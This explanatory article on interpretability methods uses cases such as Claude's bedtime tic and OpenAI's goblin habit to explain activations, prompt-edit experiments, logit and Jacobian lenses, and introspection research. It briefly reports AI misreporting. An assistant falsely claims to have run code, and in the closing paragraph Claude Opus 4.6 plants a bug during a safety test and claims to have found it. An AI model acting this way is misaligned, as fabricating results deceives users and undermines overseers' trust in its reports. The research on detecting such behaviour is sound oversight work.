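# Reading a language model's internal activations to explain odd conversational behaviour

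## What activations are and why odd replies send researchers to them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models. To choose each next word, the model does a long chain of arithmetic on the conversation so far. The intermediate results, called activations, are lists of numbers, with one list for every small piece of text at every stage of processing. Users see only the text the model produces, but researchers who have a copy of the model can also record its activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers represent and what they do. One use of this work is to explain replies that nothing in the conversation seems to account for.

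### The go-to-sleep reports

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude complained that it kept telling them to go to bed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, found hundreds of these complaints on Reddit. Some messages just said "get some rest", while others were more personal. Claude often repeated them within one session. It also got the time of day wrong. "It often does it at like 8:30 in the morning," one user wrote. PCWorld's *Claude keeps nagging users to go to sleep* (2026) reports that the habit had begun by March and appeared in models from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7. According to DPA's *Anthropic explains Claude's 'go to bed' messages as quirky AI trait* (2026), the remarks tended to follow long chats. Sam McAllister of Anthropic called the behaviour a "bit of a character tic" and hoped to fix it in future models.

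Some users suspected that the behaviour was a deliberate feature, meant either to protect their health or to save Anthropic computing power. Quiroz-Gutierrez thinks both explanations are unlikely, because Claude receives no information about how much a person uses it and because Anthropic had just secured a large amount of new computing capacity. McAllister wants to fix the behaviour, which also suggests that it wasn't planned.

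Two outside commentators offered other explanations. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, attributed the habit to training on thousands of books in which people need sleep, saying the model repeats a phrase that fits similar situations. Leo Derikiants, who runs the independent Mind Simulation Lab, suggested that the cause could be hidden instructions in the system prompt, text that the company places before every conversation. Derikiants also pointed to the context window, the limit on how much text a model can take in at once, and suggested that the model becomes more likely to produce closing phrases such as "good night" as a conversation nears that limit.

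The hidden-instruction explanation is the easiest to check, because Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its chat apps. So far the evidence is mostly against it. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, April 2026) lists the notable differences between two of these prompts, and none concerns sleep. The 9 November version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) contains a general instruction to care for the user's "mental and physical wellbeing", but none to send anyone to bed. These sources don't fully rule out a hidden instruction. The November text dates from half a year after the complaints, and Willison notes that Anthropic doesn't publish the descriptions of the model's tools. The prompt also mentions a reminder that Anthropic attaches to users' messages to keep the model to its instructions in long conversations, and DPA reports that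 the bedtime remarks appear in long conversations.

None of the three news articles reports that anyone looked inside the model, and Derikiants said a definitive answer would take further research by Anthropic. The company has researched another oddity, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Anthropic reports that reading the model's activations helped its researchers find the training data responsible.

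### Four questions inside "why did it say that?"

To some extent, the proposed explanations for the bedtime remarks answer different questions. An investigator needs to keep four of these questions separate: what the model represented, what caused the reply, which training produced that cause, and whether the model "meant" it.

The model represented whatever information its activations carried as it produced the remark. This may have been that it was late at night, that the user was tired, or that the conversation was winding down. Any of these could precede the same remark, so an investigator can't tell which it was from the remark alone.

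A cause of a reply is something that would have changed the reply if it had been different. It may be part of the input, such as a line in the system prompt or the length of the chat, or it may be an internal state. Both of Derikiants's suggestions are about causes in the input.

Liphardt's explanation is about training, so it doesn't really compete with the other two. Books about sleepy people may have supplied the phrase, while a nearly full context window triggers it. The habit could also have come from rewards instead of books. Anthropic describes rewarding its models for appropriate answers in sensitive conversations, where "appropriate" depends on feedback from real people and on the company's own idea of Claude's character. Rewarding caring answers could have led to unwanted bedtime advice as well. This is a guess, but it would fit the phrase "character tic", and it has a precedent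 in ChatGPT's habit of bringing up goblins, which OpenAI traced to training for a "nerdy" personality. If the guess is right, Anthropic would have to change the rewards and wouldn't need to change the books used in training.

The hardest question to pin down is whether the model meant its reminders to rest. Some users found them "thoughtful", and Liphardt warned against seeing a living thing behind them. Researchers can test whether the activations represented this user's need for rest and whether that representation drove the reply. If it did, a mention of breakfast would have stopped the reminder. Advice to go to bed at 8:30 in the morning looks more like a stock phrase than a response to one person's tiredness, although a model with a wrong estimate of the time would produce the same words. A recording of the activations doesn't settle whether the model felt any concern.

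### From text to activations to a reply

Before a model processes a conversation, software splits the text into tokens, which are common words and fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies form a single sequence of tokens, with markers between the turns. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in a typical large model.

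Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the output of layer ℓ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

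Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the output of the previous layer, and $h'_\ell$ is that vector after layer $\ell$ adds its attention output. The plus signs mean that each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. After layer 20, a token's vector is its starting vector plus everything the twenty layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. They usually take readings from it because whatever one layer contributes to the next has to pass through it.

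The attention and MLP calculations depend on a second set of numbers, the weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same across conversations until someone trains the model again. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular text using those weights, so changing a word early in a conversation changes the activations at that word and at the tokens after it. A habit that appears across thousands of users must come from something their conversations share, such as the weights or a recurring prompt. The activations show how the habit arises in a single conversation.

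After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

Chance plays a part in every reply, including whether it contains a bedtime remark. To use invented figures, if each reply had a 2 per cent chance of containing one, a session of fifty replies would have a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Users would therefore see the remarks mostly in long sessions even if length had no effect on any single reply. This makes the link with long chats weaker evidence for the context-window explanation than it seems.

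Training has two main phases. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any style. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on example conversations (fine-tuning), then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies and the procedure strengthens whatever behaviour received a high reward. Barez and colleagues note that many worrying behaviours, including flattery of the user, arise after pretraining, so post-training is an obvious place to look for the origin of an odd habit, though not the only one.

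### Recording activations after the event

Researchers can recover the activations behind a strange reply from a saved conversation, even if nobody recorded them at the time. They feed the whole conversation, including the reply, back through the model and store the activations. Because the tokens are already fixed, the model samples nothing at random. The same weights applied to the same tokens give the same activations, apart from small rounding differences, so the recording shows the state from which the model produced each word.

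The replay has to use the same text and the same model. A transcript that a Claude user copies out of the app lacks the system prompt, the tool descriptions and any reminders that Anthropic attached. Without them, the activations may differ from the original ones in the very places that would explain the odd reply. They may also differ in those places if the replay uses a newer version of the weights.

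The recording is also very large. According to *J-Space*, an article on the website of the AI company Hugging Face, each vector usually contains several thousand numbers, and there is one vector for each token at each layer. In a model with 60 layers and vectors of 5,000 numbers, a 10,000-token conversation produces three billion numbers. Nobody can read that many, so most methods in this field are ways of finding the few patterns that matter.

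Reading activations requires the model's weights. People who use a model through an app or a paid API normally get only text, which Barez and colleagues list as a practical limit of the approach. Anthropic can replay a Claude conversation to see the activations, but an outside critic can't do this with only the transcript. Outsiders mostly work on open-weight models, which anyone may download, and Anthropic has released some of its tools for reading activations in several of these.

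### Why researchers treat concepts as directions

A single number in the vector sometimes tracks a single concept, such as "night" or "tired user", but often it rises for several unrelated concepts, a property researchers call polysemanticity. In the residual stream, there is little reason to expect individual numbers to match single concepts, since no step of the computation there singles out individual positions in the vector. Researchers therefore look for a pattern across the whole vector, which they call a direction, and measure how far an activation points along it.

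Suppose activations had only three numbers, and the direction for "late at night" were (0.6, 0.8, 0). We measure an activation along that direction by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. The activation (3, 4, 1) gives 1.8 + 3.2 + 0 = 5, a strong reading, while (4, −3, 1) gives 2.4 − 2.4 + 0 = 0. The second activation has the larger first number, so someone who looked only at that number would wrongly conclude that the second text was the one set at night.

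Researchers can also use a direction to change an activation. Adding five times the "night" direction to (4, −3, 1) gives (7, 1, 1) and raises the reading along that direction to 5. Steering means making this kind of change while the model runs to see whether its output changes.

The evidence that real models work this way is good for some concepts and poor for others. Simple classifiers that measure along one direction can recover many properties of a text from activations, and adding a single direction can make a model refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. But Barez and colleagues also list representations that don't fit, including some that follow curved surfaces and others that spread over several interacting parts of the space. They regard the idea as a useful approximation, and add that a direction that controls refusal may not be the only or complete way the model represents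 it.

A more common difficulty is that the directions for different concepts may overlap. Models appear to represent many more concepts than their vectors have numbers, an idea known as the superposition hypothesis. If so, the directions can't all be perpendicular, and a reading along one picks up a little of the others that overlap with it. Suppose that "the conversation is ending" has the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). The activation (0, 3, 4) is exactly five times that direction, yet it reads 2.4 on "late at night". An investigator studying the bedtime remarks would want to tell these two explanations apart. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, which leaves room for directions that are nearly perpendicular, so the leakage between any two is usually much smaller than in this example, though it doesn't disappear altogether.

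### Information that is present and information that the model uses

Even a correct reading of an activation may have nothing to do with the reply. Information is present in an activation if some calculation can recover it from the numbers. The model uses that information if its later computation depends on it, so that changing the information would change the output. Information can be present without being used because, as Barez and colleagues explain, an activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

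The toy vectors show how an activation can contain accurate information about the hour that doesn't affect the choice of word. Suppose the probability of "sleep" depends only on the third number. The activation (3, 4, 1) has a reading of 5 along the "late at night" direction. Subtracting five times that direction leaves (0, 0, 1), which has a reading of zero. The third number is still 1, so "sleep" is exactly as likely as before.

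Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing information that the model uses. Removing it may leave the output unchanged because a second copy elsewhere in the network can have the same effect. Researchers therefore need to alter activations while the model is running and interpret the results carefully.

Suppose a replay of the 8:30 message gave a strong "late at night" reading just before the words "get some rest". That would show what the model represented, but not what caused the remark. If Claude had already told the user to go to bed twice in that session, the reading would hardly be surprising, since those earlier remarks are part of the text the model is processing. An investigator would do better to start from the first bedtime remark in a session than from the third.

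## What can be learned without looking inside the model

An investigator can learn from the model's replies alone how often an odd habit appears and which parts of the conversation make it more likely. Anyone who can send the model messages can collect these replies. The developer can also search the training data. Both methods take less work than studying activations, and sometimes they are enough to explain the habit.

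### Turning a complaint into a count

Nobody can count "Claude keeps telling me to go to bed" until someone decides which remarks qualify. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, define a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". By this definition, bedtime advice at 8:30 in the morning is a tic. The same words to someone who has just mentioned being awake for thirty hours are not. Wu and colleagues therefore propose measuring two rates:

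$$I = \frac{\text{replies containing the pattern}}{\text{eligible replies}} \qquad U = \frac{\text{replies in which the pattern is out of place}}{\text{eligible replies}}$$

Suppose that 40 of 200 replies contain bedtime advice, and that the advice is out of place in 10 of them. Bedtime advice then appears in 20 per cent of replies and is out of place in 5 per cent. A fix that removed only the 30 welcome reminders would cut the first figure to 5 per cent but leave the second unchanged, so users would still complain.

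Software can find the word "goblin", but deciding whether "get some rest" is out of place takes judgement. For large samples, researchers usually give this job to another language model. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) used such a judge for its catalogue of more than 1,300 patterns of odd behaviour in six open-weight models. The judge answered a list of yes/no questions for each behaviour. With an early list for self-harm, it wrongly counted advice to put ice on the skin. People then labelled transcripts by hand, and a language model revised the questions until the judge's answers consistently matched the human labels.

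The next step is to reproduce the behaviour, which requires the full input and the same model. Wu and colleagues recommend recording the exact model version, the time, the system prompt, the conversation history and the generation settings. The model's name isn't enough to identify the version. Xiaomi, for example, launched MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and replaced the model behind that name three days later.

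The investigator then samples many replies to the same input, generating each one separately because the model can copy its own earlier remarks in a single long session. Some of the behaviours in WeirdChat appear in 1 per cent of replies and others appear almost every time. At a rate of 1 per cent, there is a 74 per cent chance that thirty replies will contain no example, and it takes about 300 replies to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A few failed attempts to reproduce the behaviour a user complained about are therefore weak evidence against the complaint.

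### Changing one part of the prompt

Once the rate is known, the investigator can change one part of the input, sample again and compare. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CHIVE that automates such prompt edits. In one example, the researchers asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The model claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 replies. After the researchers renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", it made this mistake in 1 of 30. The code did the same thing in both versions, so the names were misleading the model.

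Most results are less clear-cut than this and need some arithmetic. Suppose a system prompt contains a line about caring for the user's wellbeing, and 21 of 30 replies include bedtime advice. The investigator deletes the line and samples 30 new replies, of which 6 include it. (These figures are invented.) The rates are 0.70 and 0.20, a difference of 0.50. The standard error, which measures how much that difference would vary from one pair of samples to the next, is

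$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{30} + \frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{30}} \approx 0.111$$

An approximate 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference:

$$0.50 \pm 1.96 \times 0.111 \approx 0.50 \pm 0.22$$

The true drop is therefore plausibly between 28 and 72 percentage points. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives a range of 25 to 67. Both ranges are well above zero, so chance is a poor explanation for the drop.

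This is good evidence that the line raises the rate of bedtime advice in this conversation, with this model and these settings. The line may have no effect in other conversations. It also can't be the only cause, because 6 of the 30 replies contained the advice even without the line.

The result also doesn't show which feature of the line mattered. Deleting the line made the prompt shorter, and some behaviours change after almost any edit. Karvonen and colleagues mention generated stories in which the main character's name changes from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. A sensible control is to delete another line of about the same length. If that also brings the rate down to 20 per cent, the mention of wellbeing probably wasn't important.

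Testing many edits makes a false positive more likely. If an investigator tests fifteen edits that have no effect, each against its own fresh baseline, there is about a 54 per cent chance that at least one of the 95 per cent confidence intervals will exclude zero (1 − 0.95¹⁵). The edit with the largest apparent effect therefore needs a second test on new samples before the investigator accepts the result.

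An investigator could also test the context-window explanation for Claude's bedtime remarks by adding unrelated text to a short conversation and seeing whether the remarks become more common.

### Checking the system prompt and the training data

A published system prompt is easy to read but can mislead an investigator about the cause of a behaviour. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* quotes from the instructions that OpenAI posted for its coding agent, Codex. They forbid GPT-5.5 to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons. OpenAI added this line because the model already had the habit, but someone investigating the goblins could mistake the line for the cause. OpenAI has also published a command that lets users start Codex without the goblin instructions.

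Searching the training data can show where a habit came from, but usually only the developer has the data. The developer also needs to know what to search for. In its goblin investigation, OpenAI had both the data and an obvious search term.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company explained ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins using only replies, reward scores and training data. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. These increases didn't look especially alarming at the time.

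GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase in mentions of goblins, and this time OpenAI found that most of them came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of all replies but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of goblins, which is about 78 times as many mentions per reply as in the rest of ChatGPT.

This alone doesn't identify the cause, since people who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk about fantasy games more often. So OpenAI looked at reinforcement learning, where it could compare replies to the same task. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it audited, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to replies that didn't. Users' choice of topic can't explain this preference. The percentage measures how consistent the preference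 was across datasets, not how large it was.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model was also mentioning goblins without it. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. This is possible because both conditions use the same weights, so training that makes "goblin" more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others.

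OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then made the habit worse. Some of the playful replies that earned high rewards mentioned goblins, so the model produced more such replies. Developers reuse some of a model's replies as fine-tuning examples, and the model learns from these to use the word even more readily. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The feedback loop would explain why GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

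OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so Codex needed its instruction.

The evidence against the Nerdy reward is strong, but OpenAI is right to say only that it "suggests" the habit spread from there. A direct test would be to train two copies of the model, one with the reward and one without. OpenAI doesn't report doing this or explain why the reward favoured goblins. The method would be harder to apply to bedtime advice, which comes in many wordings and is sometimes appropriate.

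### Asking the model for its reasons

The simplest approach is to ask the model why it gave an odd reply. But its training text is full of people explaining themselves, so it can produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason is true.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether such answers depend on the model's earlier activations. He showed Claude a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but forced its reply to be a random word, such as "bread". He then asked whether it had meant to say that word. The model normally answered, correctly, that the word was an accident.

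The model could have worked this out by rereading the conversation and noticing that "bread" didn't fit. To see whether its earlier activations also mattered, Lindsey repeated the test, this time steering the model by adding the direction for "bread" to its activations at the sentence, before the forced word. The model then often claimed that it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

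Lindsey ran the test on 50 pairs of sentences and words, with two controls. Adding the direction for an unrelated word didn't have the same effect, so the model wasn't just reacting to any disturbance. Adding the matching direction later, while the model was reading the follow-up question, didn't work either, so the concept had to be present before the forced word. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

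The model's answer therefore depended on its earlier activations, but it was still false, because Lindsey had chosen the word and the model's explanation for it was made up. An investigator can't assume that a self-report is true just because it depends on something inside the model.

A simpler interpretation is that the "bread" direction, when present at the sentence, just makes "bread" seem like a more likely reply. The model could then accept the word as its own without remembering or representing anything about its intentions. Lindsey doesn't claim to have found the mechanism and allows that it may be quite shallow.

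In another experiment, Lindsey told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) object in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could pass this test by noticing that something is unusual, without detecting that its activations have been changed. They added a condition that left the model's activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell it that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had produced results similar to Claude's on the original test, often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, both models still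 failed to tell the two kinds of interference apart.

Singh and colleagues re-examined studies in which models learn to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input text did as well as the models. The models could have been using clues in the text, so their success isn't evidence that they were using information about their activations.

I find this critique persuasive for the detection test, although Singh and colleagues couldn't run it on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

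It is a weaker objection to the forced-word experiment, where an unrelated concept was just as unusual but didn't have the same effect. Singh and colleagues conclude that the existing tests haven't shown that models can introspect, not that models can't.

### Training models to explain themselves

Other researchers train models to give better explanations and check the answers by experiment. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". The model had to predict whether its answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what. Before training, it got both parts right 8.9 per cent of the time. It predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers changed. After training, it got both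 parts right 83.4 per cent of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, trained to make the same predictions about Qwen, reached only 58.1 per cent. Li and colleagues take this difference as evidence that a model has some access to its own workings that other models lack.

Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage in having a model predict its own behaviour. They trained models to predict whether a given prompt edit would change their behaviour, and the models improved a great deal, even on kinds of prompt absent from the training. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict the other's behaviour, they did as well as the models that had learned to predict their own. Training models to write open-ended explanations gave mixed results. Some explanations misled capable readers with confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

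*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant and has access to its activations, but its training rewards only accurate answers about the assistant. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. The observer correctly reported that the code had never run.

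The researchers compared methods by AUROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen case of the behaviour higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing scores 0.5. Asking the assistant directly scored 0.776 on average across five evaluations, and asking the observer scored 0.907. Two larger models scored only 0.684 and 0.647 after training on the same data, which supports Li and colleagues' view that access to the model's own workings helps. However, most of these evaluations test whether a method can detect what the assistant did, and an observer that can detect whether the assistant lied about running code may not be able to explain why it lied.

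For now, an ordinary chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is best treated as a hypothesis to test. If Claude's explanation for its bedtime advice is the late hour, the investigator can change the hour and sample again. Even for their trained models, Li and colleagues recommend checking explanations with a more rigorous method when the stakes are high.

### Where outside evidence runs out

Some explanations are hard to test by editing the prompt. Suppose a model behaves unusually well, and an investigator suspects that it has recognised the conversation as a test without saying so. Making the prompt look less like a test would probably change the task too, and either change could affect the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues give this as an example where there may be no clean edit.

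Even a successful edit to the prompt doesn't show how the model produced its reply. In the invented example, the line about wellbeing might have led the model to represent the user as tired, or it might have made caring phrases more likely whatever the user's condition. Further edits could help distinguish these explanations, but an investigator can test them more directly by recording and changing the activations.

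Activations can also suggest what to look for when the replies offer no good clue. Chowdhury and colleagues still can't explain many of the behaviours in their catalogue, including a Russian answer to an English question. Searching the training data for "sleep" to explain Claude's bedtime remarks would return an enormous amount of ordinary text. If the activations just before the remark represented the end of a conversation, the developer could search the fine-tuning data for the endings of long chats.

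## Reading words from an activation with the logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The quickest way to get a clue from an activation is to turn it into words. Every language model's output step does this with the vector after the last layer by giving each token in the vocabulary a score. A lens applies the same calculation, or a corrected version of it, to a vector from an earlier layer, producing a ranked list of words for whichever layer and token the investigator chooses.

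### The logit lens

The blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020) introduced the simplest version, the logit lens. (Logits are the scores that the output step produces.) The investigator replays the conversation, takes the residual-stream vector at one token after, say, layer 40 of 60, and feeds it straight into the output step, skipping the last twenty layers. The output step rescales the vector and then measures it along one stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. If $W_U$ is the table of stored vectors, the whole calculation is

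$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. The investigator usually looks at the top ten or so words.

The logit lens works only to the extent that the skipped layers don't matter. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is $h_\ell$ plus everything the remaining layers add, and the logit lens treats those additions as zero. Little is left to add near the output, but at an early layer most of the additions are still to come. Later layers may also move a concept from one direction to another, and the output step's stored vectors fit only the directions used at the end. The logit lens can therefore return nonsense for an early activation that clearly represents a concept.

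*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out "Mars" before it could complete a prompt with "red". The logit lens showed both words in the upper layers, but below layer 58, on a scale from 0 (the first layer) to 100 (the last), it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

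### The seahorse emoji

In 2025, several chatbots insisted that there was a seahorse emoji and then failed to produce it. When Futurism asked Claude Sonnet 4, it confirmed that the emoji existed, displayed a unicorn, corrected itself and displayed a wave. Unicode, the standard that defines the emoji on phones and computers, has no seahorse. (An emoji historian reports in Get Info's *Long time no sea* that one did once exist outside Unicode.)

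In October 2025, Theia Vogel applied the logit lens to an open-weight Llama model. The lens gave "sea" and "horse" at the middle layers, and at layers nearer the output it also gave the first part of an emoji's code. The model was combining "seahorse" with "emoji", much as it would combine "fish" with "emoji" to produce a fish emoji.

The trouble comes at the output step. *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, a blog post that credits the explanation to Brian Huang, points out that the model has to build a vector resembling the stored vector of the token it is about to produce. For a seahorse emoji, there is no such stored vector. Suppose that vectors had three numbers, standing for "sea", "horse" and "emoji", and that the model had built (1, 1, 1). These are the scores:

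| Vocabulary entry | Stored vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| the word "horse" | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 2 |
| fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
| seahorse emoji | none | none |

A seahorse entry of (1, 1, 1) would have scored 3 and been chosen. Without it, the horse and the fish tie, and one is picked at random. Once the wrong emoji is in the text, the model can recognise the mistake. But nothing in the text has corrected the belief that a seahorse emoji exists, so the model builds the same combination and fails again.

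Vogel's readings help explain why the emoji came out wrong, but not why the model treated it as real. *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two guesses from Vogel. The training text may include claims that the emoji exists, since many people believe it does, or the model may have generalised from the many other sea animals in Unicode. Some newer models no longer make the mistake. In a single trial in Opper's *is there a seahorse emoji*, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 answered that there was no such emoji, while Grok 4.20 gave a made-up code for it.

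### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues improve on the logit lens by estimating what the skipped layers usually do to a vector. They make a tiny change to one number in a middle-layer activation and calculate how much each number in the final vector changes as a result. Repeating this for every pair of numbers gives a table called a Jacobian. The table differs from one text to another, so they average it over a thousand passages of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like that used in pretraining:

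$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\;i,\;j \ge i}{\mathrm{average}}\;\frac{\partial h^{(p)}_{L,j}}{\partial h^{(p)}_{\ell,i}}$$

Here $p$ is the passage, $L$ is the last layer, $i$ is the token where the change happens and $j$ is the token where they measure its effect, either the same token or a later one. The fraction stands for the table that one such choice gives, and $J_\ell$ is the average over all of them. The result is one fixed table for each layer. To read an activation, the investigator multiplies it by that layer's table before applying the output step:

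$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

To see what the extra multiplication does, suppose that vectors have two numbers, and that the output step scores "sleep" by the first and "coffee" by the second. The logit lens reads the middle-layer activation (4, 1) as "sleep". If the later layers usually swap the two numbers, $J_\ell$ turns the activation into (1, 4), and the Jacobian lens correctly reads it as "coffee". If the later layers usually leave vectors unchanged, so does $J_\ell$, and the two lenses agree.

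The averaging in the Jacobian lens separates what a model could say from what it is about to say. Suppose an activation represents France. Strengthening it raises the score of "Paris" by 2 in a text that asks for the capital, the score of "euro" by 2 in a text that asks for the currency, and the score of "France" by 1 in texts that go on to name the country. If one of ten passages asks for the capital, one asks for the currency and six go on to name the country, the average effects are 0.2 for "Paris", 0.2 for "euro" and 0.6 for "France". Averaging shrinks the effects that depend on one particular question, so the word for the concept itself ranks highest.

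In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, attributes most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to its inclusion of later tokens. He gives the example of a model processing the name Michael Jordan. It retrieves "basketball" straight away, before it can tell whether the text will mention sport. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but quite likely to appear later.

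The tuned lens, an older alternative, also uses one table per layer but trains it to predict the model's final output. It predicts that output so well that it hides the intermediate steps, so it isn't useful here. On the Mars prompt, it gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, whereas the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

### J-space

The Jacobian lens supplies one direction in activation space for every token in the vocabulary. There are more of these directions than there are numbers in a vector, so some mixture of them can reproduce any activation at all. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only small mixtures. Their J-space is the set of vectors of the form

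$$a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_k v_k, \qquad a_i \geq 0$$

where the $v_i$ are lens directions and $k$ is usually no more than 25. The part of an activation that lies in J-space is the closest vector of this kind, and everything left over lies outside it. The J-space part never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in activations. Most of what a model computes therefore has no place in a lens reading.

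The small part of an activation that lies inside J-space strongly influences what the model can report. The researchers asked Claude to think of an item in some category, such as a sport, and then name it. They took the directions for its choice and for an alternative, and split each into a part inside J-space and a part outside. Swapping the inside parts put the alternative among the model's five likeliest answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the outside parts, which held about 93 per cent of the variation, did so in only 5 per cent.

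J-space also contains intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8, and the lens gives "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changes the answer to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

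### Reactions that the model leaves out of its reply

When a word appears in a lens reading, the activation tends to make the model say that word at some point, though not necessarily next, and the model may never say it. Some of the words Gurnee and colleagues found are directly relevant to odd conversations.

In one test, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain is gone. At the word "is", well before the reply begins, the lens gives "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a normal dose of 1,000 mg, it gives "safe". The same model before post-training gives words such as "pain" and "feels" for both doses. In nine conversations about bereavement, words of sympathy also appear earlier in the post-trained model, while it is still processing the user's message. An investigator who reads only the activations from the reply could miss where a reaction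 began.

Another experiment made Claude write against its own preferences. The researchers asked it to choose between options with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then began its reply for it with the option it had rejected. Just after those forced words, the lens gave "BUT". The model hardly ever objected in writing, and in 88 per cent of cases it went on to argue for the forced option. "BUT" was much weaker when the forced words were a factual error or a choice that didn't fit someone else's views, so it is unlikely to be a general response to wrong statements. However, "despite" and "although" also appeared in those cases.

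The evidence about "damn" is harder to interpret. Claude had to copy out a sentence without thinking of a particular concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but the concept nearly always appeared in the readings anyway. "Damn" appeared in 82 per cent of trials and words beginning with "fail" in 93 per cent, against 30 and 17 per cent before post-training. Neither appeared when Claude was told to think of the concept. The words may show that the model had noticed its own failure, or the instruction alone might have produced them. The model almost never managed to suppress the concept, so there were too few successful trials to tell which explanation is right.

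In a safety test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model searched some code for a bug, found none, and decided to plant one and claim to have found it. The lens gave "panic" at a comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception.

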